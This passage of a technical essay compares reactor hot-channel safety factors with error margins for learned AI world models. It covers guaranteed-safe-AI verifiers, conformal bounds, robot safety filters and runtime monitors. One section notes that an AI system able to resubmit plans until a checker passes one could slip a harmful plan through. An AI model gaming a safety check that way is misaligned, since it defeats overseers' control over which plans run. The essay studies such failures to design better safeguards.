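Rosen went further and proposed discussing a general moratorium on increases in reactor power until enough experience had accumulated. The restrictions on Oconee followed the same idea more narrowly. The Atomic Energy Commission approved the densification analysis for the first fuel cycle only, limited the fuel to the equivalent of 7,500 hours at full power, and required a better model of cladding collapse before the second cycle.

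## Error margins on learned models

Like reactor designers, control engineers add margins for model error when they design robots and vehicles, and some AI researchers want to use such margins to guarantee the safety of AI systems. Many of their models are learned, meaning that a program fits them to data instead of deriving them from physics.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a family of designs with three parts:

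- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A **safety specification** states, in the model's variables, which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on a probability, that the AI system meets the specification according to the model.

One example is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification forbids sequences that could help to produce a pathogen, the world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the AI system checks that the risk from each sequence stays below a conservative bound. Reactor licensing similarly separates the limits on fuel, the core model and the analysis that compares them.

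Because the proof is about the model, Dalrymple and colleagues set conditions on it. The model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate those effects. It has to describe the world in enough detail to express the specification, and it has to represent the uncertainty in each of its pieces and the domain where each applies.

The model's formal definition covers both uncertainty that has a probability and uncertainty for which nobody can justify one. To allow for the second kind, it lets the model return a set of probability distributions for each state and action instead of a single distribution. For example, the model can list a range of possible human behaviours, and the verifier then has to check the specification against all of them.

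They also want operators to monitor the model while the AI system runs. If observations contradict the model's predictions, a backup system takes over and brings the equipment to a safe state, because simply switching off the controller could be dangerous, as it would be in a moving car. Operators can also run the system for a fixed period and verify it again before the next, much as the Atomic Energy Commission approved Oconee's densification analysis for one fuel cycle.

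A simple formula carries model error into the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an AI system that provably meets its specification in the model for n steps should meet it in the world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at 0.1 percent, the formula gives only a 37 percent chance of no error after 1,000 steps. Reaching 95 percent requires an ε of about 0.005 percent, the same as for each of 1,000 independent hot spots. The formula assumes that the chance of a new error stays below ε at every step, regardless of what happened in earlier steps. Any value of ε is also hard to justify for a learned model, because such models can be confidently wrong in new situations.

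The world may be too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but an explicit assumption can still be wrong. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But the system needs to predict only what affects its plan, whereas a safety specification also covers side effects that make no difference to the plan's success.

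### Shrinking the safe region

Suppose an engineer designs a controller using a simplified model of a machine, and the machine's output never differs from the model's by more than ε. The engineer can shrink the permitted region by ε on every side and design the controller to keep the model inside the smaller region. Girard (2010), in *Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation*, proved that this works if states of the model and the machine can be paired in a way that meets two conditions:

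- The outputs of paired states are within ε of each other.
- Whenever either system moves under some command, the other can move under the same command to a state that is again paired with it.

For a safe region S, the smaller region is

C_ε(S) = all points of S that have no point outside S within a distance ε.

The controller keeps the model's output in C_ε(S), so the machine's output, which is at most ε away, is in S. After the next command the states are paired again, so the same reasoning applies at every later step. The error does not build up, unlike the failure probability implied by (1 − ε)ⁿ.

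Girard also bounded how much the margin can restrict the controller. The controller permits every action that the best possible controller would permit if the safe region shrank by 2ε on each side. In a hypothetical corridor 10 metres wide with ε at 0.3 metres, the model has to stay between 0.3 and 9.7 metres. The controller is at least as permissive as the best possible one confined to the space between 0.6 and 9.4 metres.

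The weak point is ε, which has to hold for every state and command the controller may use, including untested ones. Engineers can prove that a value of ε holds if they have equations for both systems, but a claim about the physical machine then depends on whether the machine's equations are right.

A proven margin can also be very large. *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations* (2016) extends the idea to systems with random disturbances. In one test, a controller designed on a smaller model operated a system with five state variables. From one starting point, the system had a proven probability of at least 67 percent of staying in the safe region, and it stayed there in 99.87 percent of 100,000 simulated runs. The proven limit on the failure rate was therefore about 250 times the simulated rate. Multiplying the worst-case values of all the hot-channel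 subfactors similarly produces a larger margin than needed.

Other researchers have tried to work without the machine's equations. *A New Simulation Metric to Determine Safe Environments and Controllers* (2019) describes how to enlarge the regions a system must avoid, and shrink those it must stay in, by a bound on the distance between the model's path and the system's. According to the paper, the new specification can be so strict that a provably safe controller exists in very few environments. *Symbolic Abstractions From Data* (2021) estimates the relation between model and system from samples. A controller designed on the model then meets, with a stated confidence, the specification loosened by ε. An engineer who needs to meet the original specification therefore has to tighten it before designing the controller.

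### Planning for the worst model

A designer can instead leave the specification alone and replace the single model with a set U of models that the data do not rule out. The designer then looks for the policy π, a rule for choosing actions, with the best worst case:

choose π to maximise [the minimum of J(π, m) over all models m in U].

J measures safety, for example as the smallest distance between a robot and any obstacle. If U contains the true system with probability 1 − δ, then with at least that probability the true value of J is no lower than the calculated minimum. Westinghouse's bounding envelope also takes the worst of many cases, but its cases are states of the core under one model, not different models as in U.

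The guarantee is only as good as the evidence that U contains the true system. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (2022) proves that a shield, a program that overrides unsafe actions, keeps the system safe with high probability over a fixed number of steps. The proof assumes that the learned model is close to the real environment with high probability.

Robotics researchers have estimated a simple model's error by comparing the model with a detailed simulator. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) uses an error estimate that varies with the state and the command. A controller designed without this estimate violated its specification in the simulator, while one designed with it did not.

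A gap that leaves out randomness can still be too small. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, took a controller with a deterministic gap and ran it 1,000 times from the same starting point in a simulator with random disturbances. The simulated robot hit an obstacle in 44 runs. Their own method estimates the gap from repeated runs:

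1. Choose sample states so that every possible state is within a distance r of one of them.
2. At each sample state, run the simulator N times for each command and average the results.
3. Fit a function g(x, u) of state x and command u that exceeds the difference between this average and the model's prediction by at least d at every sample. Make its maximum as small as possible.
4. Add an allowance for states between the samples and another for the limited number of runs.

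If both sampling allowances equal d, the result for one state variable is

γ(x, u) = g(x, u) + L × r + d,

where L is a limit on how quickly the quantities involved can change from one state to another. The formula bounds the gap with probability at least 1 − 3V ÷ (d²N), where V is the largest variance of the simulator's next state. If a robot's simulated position scatters with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres and d is 1 centimetre, 95 percent confidence takes 240 runs for every sample state and command.

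This γ bounds the gap between the model and a simulator in the average next state, so a controller must also allow for scatter around that average. The bound does not cover the gap between the simulator and a physical robot, which Sangeerth and colleagues assume is small. An error that the model and the simulator share would not appear in the comparison, as with the two flux-map programs that used the same calculated ratios.

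An older method takes the uncertainty from the learned model itself. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate*, studied programs that learn by trial and error. Their learned model gives a range of possible futures, and so a distribution for the worst future violation of a safety constraint. They approximated this with a normal distribution and required a high quantile to be no greater than zero:

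mean + k × standard deviation ≤ 0.

If an action failed the test during training, a second policy, whose only objective was to minimise violations, took over. On simulated control and navigation tasks, the method greatly reduced violations during training and performed about as well as its competitors. The formula looks like a 95/95 limit, but its standard deviation comes from the model under test, so an error that the model makes consistently does not increase the standard deviation.

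### Bounds from past errors

Conformal prediction requires no theory of why a model is wrong, only a record of its past errors. An engineer sorts N past errors from smallest to largest and takes as the bound, q, the one at position

(N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

The next error is then no larger than q with probability at least 1 − α. With 19 past errors and α at 0.05, q is the largest of the 19. If the new error arises in the same way as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding q.

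Wilks's method needs 59 runs because the 95/95 criterion is stricter. The conformal figure of 95 percent is an average over the sets of 19 errors the engineer might have collected. The chance that any one set gives a bound covering at least 95 percent of future errors is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62 percent.

Conformal prediction requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. This requirement is weaker than independence, but it fails when conditions change. Measurements of new fuel pellets, for example, could not have bounded the pellets' density after months of irradiation.

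Adaptive conformal inference relaxes this condition by adjusting the bound after every prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use the rule

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ × (α − missₜ),

where miss is 1 if the latest error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. The program uses the current αₜ to pick the next bound from the record of errors. With their values of 0.2 for α and 0.05 for λ, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which widens the next bound, and each success raises it by 0.01. One miss therefore offsets four successes, which pulls the long-run miss rate towards 20 percent.

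Whatever the data, the miss rate over T steps differs from α by at most

[max(α, 1 − α) + λ] ÷ (λ × T).

For these values the limit is 17 ÷ T. After 100 steps, the miss rate could still be as high as 37 percent. The formula also doesn't restrict when the misses occur, so they could all come in the few seconds before a collision.

### A safety filter that tracks prediction error

Cao and Bansal applied this rule to robots that use a learned world model to predict the consequences of their actions. The model compresses camera images into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises the scene, and predicts the next latent state for a proposed action. For that predicted state, a safety filter computes a value V, an estimate of how close the robot would come to failure if it acted as safely as possible from then on. If V is at or below a threshold, the filter replaces the proposed action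 with a safer one.

Because the filter learns V from the model's own simulated futures, an error in the model also distorts V. Cao and Bansal therefore compare each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next camera images. The distance between them is the prediction error, and adaptive conformal inference turns the recent errors into a radius q. The filter then uses the worst value within that radius of the prediction ẑ:

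V(pessimistic) = minimum of V(z) over all z within min(q, q_max) of ẑ.

The cap, q_max, comes from a separate set of recorded runs. Without the cap, the radius could become infinite, and the filter would have to account for states that make no physical sense. At the start of a run, when few errors are available, the filter uses q_max as the radius.

The first test involved a simulated car avoiding obstacles. The world model learned from 1,500 runs on normal ground, and the researchers then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The prediction error rose sharply when the car entered the zone, and the new filter steered it clear of the obstacles. Existing filters, which use other warning signals, let the car collide. One of them, UNISafe, measures disagreement among several learned predictors, but the predictors made similar errors, so their disagreement was no higher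 inside the zone than outside. Another, ACoFi, checks whether the safety values are consistent with one another, but they remained consistent with the wrong model.

In the second simulation, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The model learned from 3,000 scripted runs, of which 1,286 were failures. Under the conditions the model had learned from, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. When the researchers changed the model's time step or delayed its camera images, the new filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or LatentSafe, a filter that does not adapt. UNISafe had even fewer failures but often stopped the arm from finishing. The new filter also left more runs unfinished than it had under the original conditions, partly because the program controlling the arm had not learned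 how to resume after an intervention.

For the hardware test, the same type of arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The model learned from 350 successful and 150 failed throws. Cao and Bansal then replayed 20 successful and 20 failed throws in each of three conditions with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. A rescue means the filter prevented a failure that had occurred in the original throw.

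| Filter | Warning signal | Normal throws | Sudden, forceful throws | Images delayed by 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentSafe | None | Many rescues | Few rescues | At most half as many rescues as the new filter |
| ACoFi | Consistency of safety values | Many rescues | Few rescues | At most half as many |
| UNISafe | Disagreement among predictors | Many rescues | Many rescues | At most half as many |
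| New filter | Observed prediction error | Many rescues | Many rescues | Most rescues |

The ten-step delay is two-thirds of a second at the arm's control rate of 15 steps per second. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but within the 67 milliseconds available.

These results are good evidence that observed errors can reveal a problem that a model's own uncertainty estimate misses. The hardware evidence is limited despite the 480 runs, because each filter was tested on only 20 failed throws per condition, so each rescue counts for 5 percentage points. The replays also followed recorded movements, so they did not test how the arm would move after an intervention.

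The proven guarantee is much weaker than the experimental results. It limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot fails. With the hardware settings, there is at least a 75 percent probability that the fraction of errors exceeding the radius is no more than 0.45 + 17/T, where T is the number of steps in the run. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, that is 56 percent. The guarantee holds only if the new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, and Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter's own interventions can break that condition. They describe the method as reactive and claim no formal guarantee of safety.

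The error signal also depends partly on the model. The program that infers the actual latent state uses both the predicted state and the camera images, so part of an error could appear in both states and cancel when they are compared. The "measured" rod powers in a flux map have the same weakness. The error signal also misses any difference that the latent state doesn't represent.

### Which prediction errors matter

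A world model can be accurate on average and still lead to an unsafe choice. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 163 works, traces errors through six stages (data, internal state, prediction, plan, action and feedback). In the survey's terms, an error is decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant decision, such as which plan ranks as safest or whether a plan meets its constraints. For a car, a one-metre error in the position of a wall 50 metres away may change nothing, while a 20-centimetre error in the width of a gap could cause a crash.

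The survey separates evidence about predictions, plans, executed behaviour and long-term operation, since success at one level does not establish success at the next. The safety filter tests are evidence about executed behaviour but not about months of use. According to Wang and colleagues, few studies trace the full path from a prediction to its consequences. Errors also accumulate when a model predicts many steps ahead. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey, lists this among the field's persistent problems.

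Wang and colleagues also warn that a planner tends to choose actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A margin based on the model's typical error can therefore be too small for the actions the planner picks. Reactor designers face this problem when they use a learned model to choose a loading pattern.

### Learned predictors of peaking factors

Before each fuel cycle, designers compare many loading patterns, and a learned predictor can estimate each one's peaking factors much faster than a core simulator. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics*, trace such predictors back to the last century. In an early example, Kim and colleagues trained a neural network for reloading a pressurized water reactor. The aim was to maximize the multiplication factor while keeping the local power peaking factor below a set value.

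In the 2000s, other groups predicted peaking factors and optimised loading patterns with support vector regression, a method of fitting functions to examples. Ortiz and colleagues used neural networks to predict core parameters and optimise loading patterns for boiling water reactors. Publications on machine learning in reactor physics have increased sharply since 2020, but Zhang and colleagues find the research somewhat fragmented and conclude that the models need to generalise better. A model trained on one type of fuel may be unreliable for a core that mixes that fuel with another.

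A predictor trained on a simulator's results adds its own error to the simulator's. Suppose the predicted peak differs from the simulator's by a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percent. For a pattern chosen at random, the predictor then has a 5 percent chance of underestimating the peak by more than 3.3 percent. Combining this 3.3 percent with the simulator's 5 percent allowance, as the root of the sum of squares, gives a total allowance of 6 percent.

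An optimizer, however, chooses the pattern with the lowest predicted peak. If it compares 1,000 patterns with the same true peak, it picks the one whose peak the model underestimates most. On average, the lowest of 1,000 independent errors is 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, so the chosen pattern's true peak would be about 6.5 percent higher than predicted. That is nearly twice the 3.3 percent bound and more than the allowance for the simulator.

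The effect is smaller for real patterns because their true peaks differ. If those peaks have a standard deviation of 5 percent, the average underestimate for the chosen pattern falls to about 2.4 percent. This underestimate is still a bias, so it should not be included in the root-sum-square of the random errors.

Conformal prediction does not solve this problem if the past errors come from randomly chosen patterns, because the error on the optimizer's chosen pattern is not exchangeable with them. A designer could instead require a bound that holds for all 1,000 patterns at once. To limit the chance that any underestimate exceeds the bound to 5 percent, the margin must be 3.88 standard deviations, as for 1,000 independent hot spots, which is 7.8 percent here.

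A better remedy is to recalculate the chosen pattern with the licensed core simulator, which removes the predictor's error from the safety analysis. A poor predictor can still waste time or miss a better pattern, but it cannot make an unsafe one appear acceptable. The recalculation must cover steady operation as well as the control rod positions and xenon distributions used to set the bounding envelope.

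The simulator has errors too, and a search guided by its results will favour patterns whose peaks it underestimates. Pin-power reconstruction, for example, is least accurate where fresh and depleted assemblies are adjacent, and loading patterns differ in how many such pairs they have. Rerunning the simulator cannot reveal this error, so designers need flux maps from cores with similar patterns to check for it.

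## Could such a factor bound what an AI world model leaves out?

An AI world model that predicts averages has much the same weakness as a core simulator, because harm falls on particular people and places that the averages don't distinguish. Nobody appears to have proposed hot-channel factors for AI world models or argued against them, so the comparison that follows is original analysis.

Researchers have drawn other lessons for AI from the nuclear field. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. These works concern the early history of nuclear technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation.

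The nearest precedent is a more general kind of safety factor. In mechanical engineering, a safety factor is the largest load a part can bear divided by the load it was designed for. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, carry the idea over as a worst-case ratio,

max over θ of R(h, θ) ÷ R\*(θ).

Here θ is what the designer does not know about the conditions of use, R(h, θ) is the average loss of model h in those conditions, and R\*(θ) is the lowest average loss a designer who knew θ could achieve. Both are averages, so the ratio does not limit the harm to any one person.

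They also suggest capping the risk of harm to a protected group, such as a racial minority, at 5/4 of the risk to everyone else. This cap compares averages too. If the average harm is 1.25 units in a protected group of 500 people and 1 unit elsewhere, the cap is met even if one member suffers all 625 units of the group's harm.

Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, recommend factors of safety and bounding analysis for systems built on large language models because nobody can list all their hazards or estimate the probabilities. They present both as general strategies, without calculated values. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that the AI safety field has adopted terms from safety engineering while weakening the methods behind them. A "hot-channel factor" for a world model would deserve that criticism unless it were supported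 by evidence comparable to the flux maps and factory measurements behind the reactor factors.

### What the factor has to cover

Let c be a state of the world as the model describes it, and m(c) the average harm in that state. Many detailed states of the world look identical to the model. Call the set of them X(c), and let hᵢ(x) be the harm to cell i in the detailed state x, where a cell is the smallest unit of concern, such as one person. The factor F is large enough if

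F ≥ max over all x in X(c) and all i of [hᵢ(x) ÷ m(c)],

and this has to hold for every state c that the AI system could bring about. The condition assumes that the average is right. An error in m(c) needs its own allowance, like the 5 percent for calculation error in F_Q.

If the average is all that anyone knows, and harm cannot be negative, the smallest guaranteed F follows in three steps:

1. N equal cells with average m have a total of N × m.
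2. No cell is negative, so no cell can exceed the total. F = N is therefore always enough.
3. One cell could hold the entire total while the others hold nothing, and the average would still be m. No F below N is therefore guaranteed.

If 1,000 people receive a mean dose of 1, one person could receive as much as 1,000. The same reasoning applied to the AP1000's 41,448 fuel rods gives an upper bound of 41,448 for F_ΔH, whereas the design limit is 1.65. The whole difference comes from knowledge about the core: its loading pattern, the behaviour of neutrons, the operating rules and the measurements that check them.

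No finite F works for quantities that can be negative, such as changes in income, because other people's gains can cancel out one person's enormous loss. Smaller cells also raise the bound, as when dividing each person's day into 24 hours turns 1,000 cells into 24,000.

The average does limit how many people can be badly affected. If the mean is 1, at most 20 of the 1,000 people can receive 50 or more. To limit the worst dose itself, an analyst needs some further fact about the individual doses:

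| Known about the 1,000 doses, besides their mean of 1 | Smallest guaranteed F |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 |
| Their standard deviation is 0.5 | 16.8 |
| None exceeds 5 | 5 |
| The highest is at most 3 times the lowest | 2.99 |

### Sound bounds and useful bounds

Advocates of guaranteed safe AI do not claim that a world model must be exact. Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*, asks for a "sound overapproximation", a model whose claims are all true but may be loose. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without giving its exact value. A hot-channel factor is a bound of this kind, and F = N shows that a sound bound can be almost useless.

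Critics doubt that anyone can find sound bounds that are also tight enough to use. One commenter on Ammann's post called the claim "risible", and another asked what a sound overapproximation of human psychology would look like. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather work directly on determining which threats matter and why. His objection applies fully to F, because the inequality can be written in one line and nearly all the work lies in establishing what X(c) contains.

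In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs concern systems of symbols, not physical machines. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof did not cover the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, so on those figures perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to 40 percent.

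Reactor practice gives each side some support. The 95/95 criterion is a statistical claim about a model that engineers have tested, and regulators accept it without a proof about every rod. Dickson says it would be much more reasonable for advocates to want formal models only for rough estimates of tolerances and failure rates, and a hot-channel factor is such an estimate. On the other side, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a deeper theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4 percent. Hatfield-Dodds himself wants formal methods to be one of the approaches used.

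Whether a useful F exists therefore depends on the application. Reactor designers rely on five premises, and each has a counterpart for a world model.

### The harm scales with a modelled variable

The power of a hot spot is a multiple of a quantity the core model calculates, so a multiplier is a natural way to express the allowance. A multiplier did not suit the mechanisms that the factors missed, such as a blocked coolant path.

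A world model can have this link for some harms. For example, the damage a vehicle does in a collision rises with its speed, and a driving model will surely include speed. But if the model predicts zero harm, multiplying by F still gives zero. If it predicts that a corridor is empty, an F of 50 gives the same predicted harm to people in it as an F of 1.

Some learned models are trained to predict only what their task requires, so they can lose a variable that matters for safety. Wang and colleagues note that two histories may be equivalent for predicting a reward yet differ in something that determines which action is safe. Nothing in the training makes such a model keep that difference.

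An engineer could add a constant and use F × m + a as the bound. But the size of a has to come from evidence about the missing harm, and anyone with that evidence could probably add the variable to the model.

A better reply is to choose a variable without which the harm cannot happen. Ammann's example is a machine that synthesises DNA. A program would compare every protein of a virus with every protein on the surface of human cells and check whether any pair could let the virus in. If none could, the virus would not infect anyone. The program would not need to predict the course of a disease. Because the bound is conservative, the test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

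A test for viral entry closes only one route to harm, though. Dickson points out that a sequence could also cause harm if someone inserted it directly into a human cell's DNA with a gene-editing tool, which the test would not detect. One commenter on Dickson's post objects that he attacks a much broader proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made, which concerned certain pathogens and not every harmful use of DNA. The objection is fair, and it also shows that this premise holds only for narrowly defined harms.

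### Something limits the fine variation

Heat spreads through a fuel plate, and inspectors reject plates with too much uranium in one spot, so a reactor designer can rule out most of the extreme cases in X(c). Some physical harms have similar limits. Wind dilutes smoke, and a motor can deliver only limited force.

Harms that pass through people's decisions are often not smoothed in this way. A fraudulent message can cost one person their entire savings and have no effect on the next thousand recipients. Ammann accepts that guaranteed safe methods are less suited to problems that depend on individual human actions which do not average out. Even where the actions do average out, the law of large numbers only makes the average predictable and does not bring the worst case closer to it.

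Inspection also cannot easily replace physics when the fine state is a person. Dickson describes a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce about 1.4 billion terabytes.

However, a cap on each cell is enough to set a bound without a map, and designers can often build in such a cap. Suppose an AI system manages payments for 1,000 customers, and the model predicts an average loss of £1 from errors. With that average, one customer could still lose £1,000. If the bank's software blocks any loss above £20 per customer, F falls from 1,000 to 20, and nobody has to predict which customers will lose money. The cap limits only the direct loss, however, and losing £20 can still cause a missed rent payment and an eviction.

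### The measured errors come from the right population

A boiling correlation is valid for the grids, pressures and flows in its tests, and engineers must revalidate it for new ones. For machine learning, *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes the safety margin as the difference between a model's performance on its training data and its performance in the open world. Engineers can measure that difference only after the model has run in the open world, whereas a reactor designer needs the corresponding factor before startup.

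The population can also change afterwards. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aircraft software, which is frozen once certified, with AI systems that developers keep retraining, combining with other models and connecting to new tools. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who get used to autonomous vehicles and start driving more aggressively around them. A failure rate from a million earlier miles might then no longer hold. Dalrymple and colleagues also advise designers to assume that powerful AI systems will create unprecedented situations.

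The planner itself causes a less obvious change of population. Like an optimizer choosing a loading pattern, it favours the plans whose harm the model underestimates most. If n plans would all do the same harm and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, all n underestimates stay below z standard deviations with probability

Φ(z)ⁿ,

where Φ(z) is the probability for a single plan. With 1,000 plans this reaches one half only at z = 3.2.

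| Plans compared | Average underestimate for the chosen plan | Chance that it exceeds the 95% bound for a random plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 10 | 1.5 standard deviations | 40% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | Almost 100% |

As with loading patterns, the effect is weaker when the plans' true harms differ. If they vary as much as the errors do, the average underestimate for the best of 1,000 plans falls to 2.3 standard deviations.

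Choosing plans by their average can also raise the peak, even when the model's averages are correct. Suppose plan A gives each of 1,000 people a dose of 1, and plan B gives one person a dose of 900 and everyone else nothing. A planner that minimises the average chooses plan B, whose average is 0.9, and the required F rises from 1 to 1,000. No process in a reactor core selects for concentrated power in this way, although designers of loading patterns have to watch for a milder version of the problem.

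Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this danger as Goodhart's law, under which a proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary situations can stop tracking it once a system optimises the proxy. They prefer specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that nothing is left to optimise. A rule that the average must not exceed 1 would at least stop rewarding plan B for its average of 0.9. But both plans would then pass, and B would still be chosen if it were cheaper.

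The main remedy, as with loading patterns, is to recheck the chosen plan with a separate model. If the second model's errors are independent of the first's, its estimate for the chosen plan has an average error of zero, and the optimistic bias of 3.2 standard deviations disappears. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both were trained on the same data, a bias of about 1.6 standard deviations remains.

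Rechecking also has to stay outside the search, because an AI system that can resubmit until something passes could get a harmful plan through. Suppose the second model wrongly passes each harmful plan with an independent probability of 1 in 100. After 100 harmful plans, the probability that at least one has passed is 63 percent. Keeping that probability at 5 percent requires either a check that passes only about 1 harmful plan in 2,000 or a strict limit on resubmissions.

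### Someone knows the damage threshold

F gives the worst local value, which is useful only if someone knows what value does damage. For uranium dioxide fuel, one such value is the melting point, which does not depend on anyone's opinion. Toxicologists can establish comparable limits for some poisons, and engineers can test how much force breaks a bone.

Other thresholds depend partly on judgement. Varshney and Alemzadeh count an unwanted outcome as a harm only if its severity exceeds some level, and they note that society tolerates far more deaths from motor vehicles than from commercial aircraft. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, developers and regulators increasingly use limits on computing power, capability or a safety score as proxies for acceptable safety, though these limits are often incomplete or depend on context. A limit on computing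 power resembles a limit on a reactor's total power, which does not show how close the hottest rod is to damage.

Thresholds also differ between people. If Tᵢ is the dose that harms person i, the quantity to bound is

max over i of [hᵢ ÷ Tᵢ],

and the person with the highest dose may not be the one in most danger. Someone who receives 2 units and can tolerate 1 is worse off than someone who receives 10 and can tolerate 20. Reactor designers deal with this when they calculate the DNBR, because the heat flux that causes DNB varies along the channel. They have a correlation for it. A world model would need an equivalent for people's vulnerability, which is likely to be harder to measure than the dose.

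An engineer can avoid part of the difficulty by using the threshold of the most sensitive person. Ammann similarly proposes specifying which states a system must not enter, instead of trying to write down everything people value. Both approaches forbid some harmless actions, and both still depend on someone correctly identifying the most sensitive person or the bad states.

### Monitoring catches a breach in time

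Operators reduce a reactor's power if F_Q exceeds its limit. The equivalent for a world model is a runtime monitor with a backup system, which works if

time to notice + time to act < time until the harm is done.

Ammann describes a design that makes the condition easier to meet. An advanced controller runs the system, and a verifier checks only that a backup controller could still recover it over the next two steps or so. If the check fails, the backup takes over at once. The verifier doesn't have to predict the distant future, but the design requires a backup that can bring the system to safety. An electrical grid could plausibly have such a backup, but there is none for a message that thousands of people have already read.

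The possible responses also depend on how much time there is. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that a person can examine a doubtful case if there is enough time, but if the system must respond within milliseconds, the only option is an automatic stop, like a dead man's switch on a train.

The monitor also needs finer resolution than the model. If one person's dose rises from 1 to 51 while 999 others stay at 1, the average rises by only 5 percent. A monitor that tracks the average might not distinguish that rise from noise.

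Runtime monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee is conditional on the model and a monitor tests that condition. Plants continue to take flux maps after the NRC has approved the core calculation for the same reason. One commenter on Ammann's post thought monitoring an excellent idea but pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. The commenter is right, though, that if a system depends on its monitor, the proof alone should not be advertised.

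### Three cases

The premises hold to very different degrees in different applications. The robot, the region and the chatbot below are hypothetical.

| Premise | Robot near people | Regional air pollution | Misleading chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm scales with a modelled variable | For contact force, but not for a person the robot has not seen | Yes, with emissions | No such variable |
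| Something limits fine variation | Speed limits and rounded edges | Mixing in the air | Little, and copying adds to it |
| Errors come from the right population | In homes and tasks like those tested | Until a plan moves the sources | Nobody has measured them |
| Someone knows the threshold | Tests can establish it | Roughly, with sensitive people at more risk | People disagree |
| Monitoring is fast enough | Only with automatic stops | For slow exposure, but not for a sudden leak | Usually not |

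For a robot, contact pressure is the closest match to a hot-channel factor. Suppose the world model predicts a force of 50 newtons and assumes that it spreads over 10 square centimetres, an average of 5 newtons per square centimetre. If a sharp edge concentrates the force on a tenth of a square centimetre, the pressure is 500 newtons per square centimetre, so F would have to be 100. If an inspector verifies that no exposed part can touch a person over less than 2 square centimetres, F falls to 5. This is a real bound, based on physics and an inspection, but it fails as soon as the robot picks up a kitchen knife, which the inspection did not cover.

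Distance needs an added margin instead of a multiplier. If the robot moves at up to 1 metre per second, a person moves at up to 2, and the robot takes 0.3 seconds to notice and stop, the gap between them can shrink by 0.9 metres before the robot stops. With another 0.1 metres for error in the person's position, the robot has to keep at least 1 metre away.

A margin around each person the model tracks does not protect a person who is missing from its state. Wang and colleagues describe a robot whose internal state drops an obstacle hidden from view, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner takes it. Cao and Bansal's safety filter widens its margin after predictions go wrong, but in this case the first wrong prediction may come when the person steps out. Treating every hidden space as occupied would restore the bound but slow the robot.

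One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is a household robot whose specification requires that no harm comes to people. Their short description of its world model lists home layouts, tasks and constraints on the robot, but a working version would also need the positions and likely movements of the people. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained in a simulation that replaces the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot beat most human players, but the simplification has no certified error bound. A bad prediction only loses that robot a point, so its errors need only be tolerable on average, which would not be enough for a robot working around people.

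Suppose a model predicts one average pollution level for a region of 400,000 homes, and engineers measure 59 homes chosen at random. By Wilks's method, the highest ratio they find between a home's level and the average covers at least 95 percent of homes with 95 percent confidence. If that ratio is 2.5 and the regional average is 10 units, the factor gives 25 units for a highly exposed home. This is a respectable estimate and much better than an F of 400,000, but up to 20,000 homes could still be above it, and they are likely to be clustered near the same few roads and chimneys.

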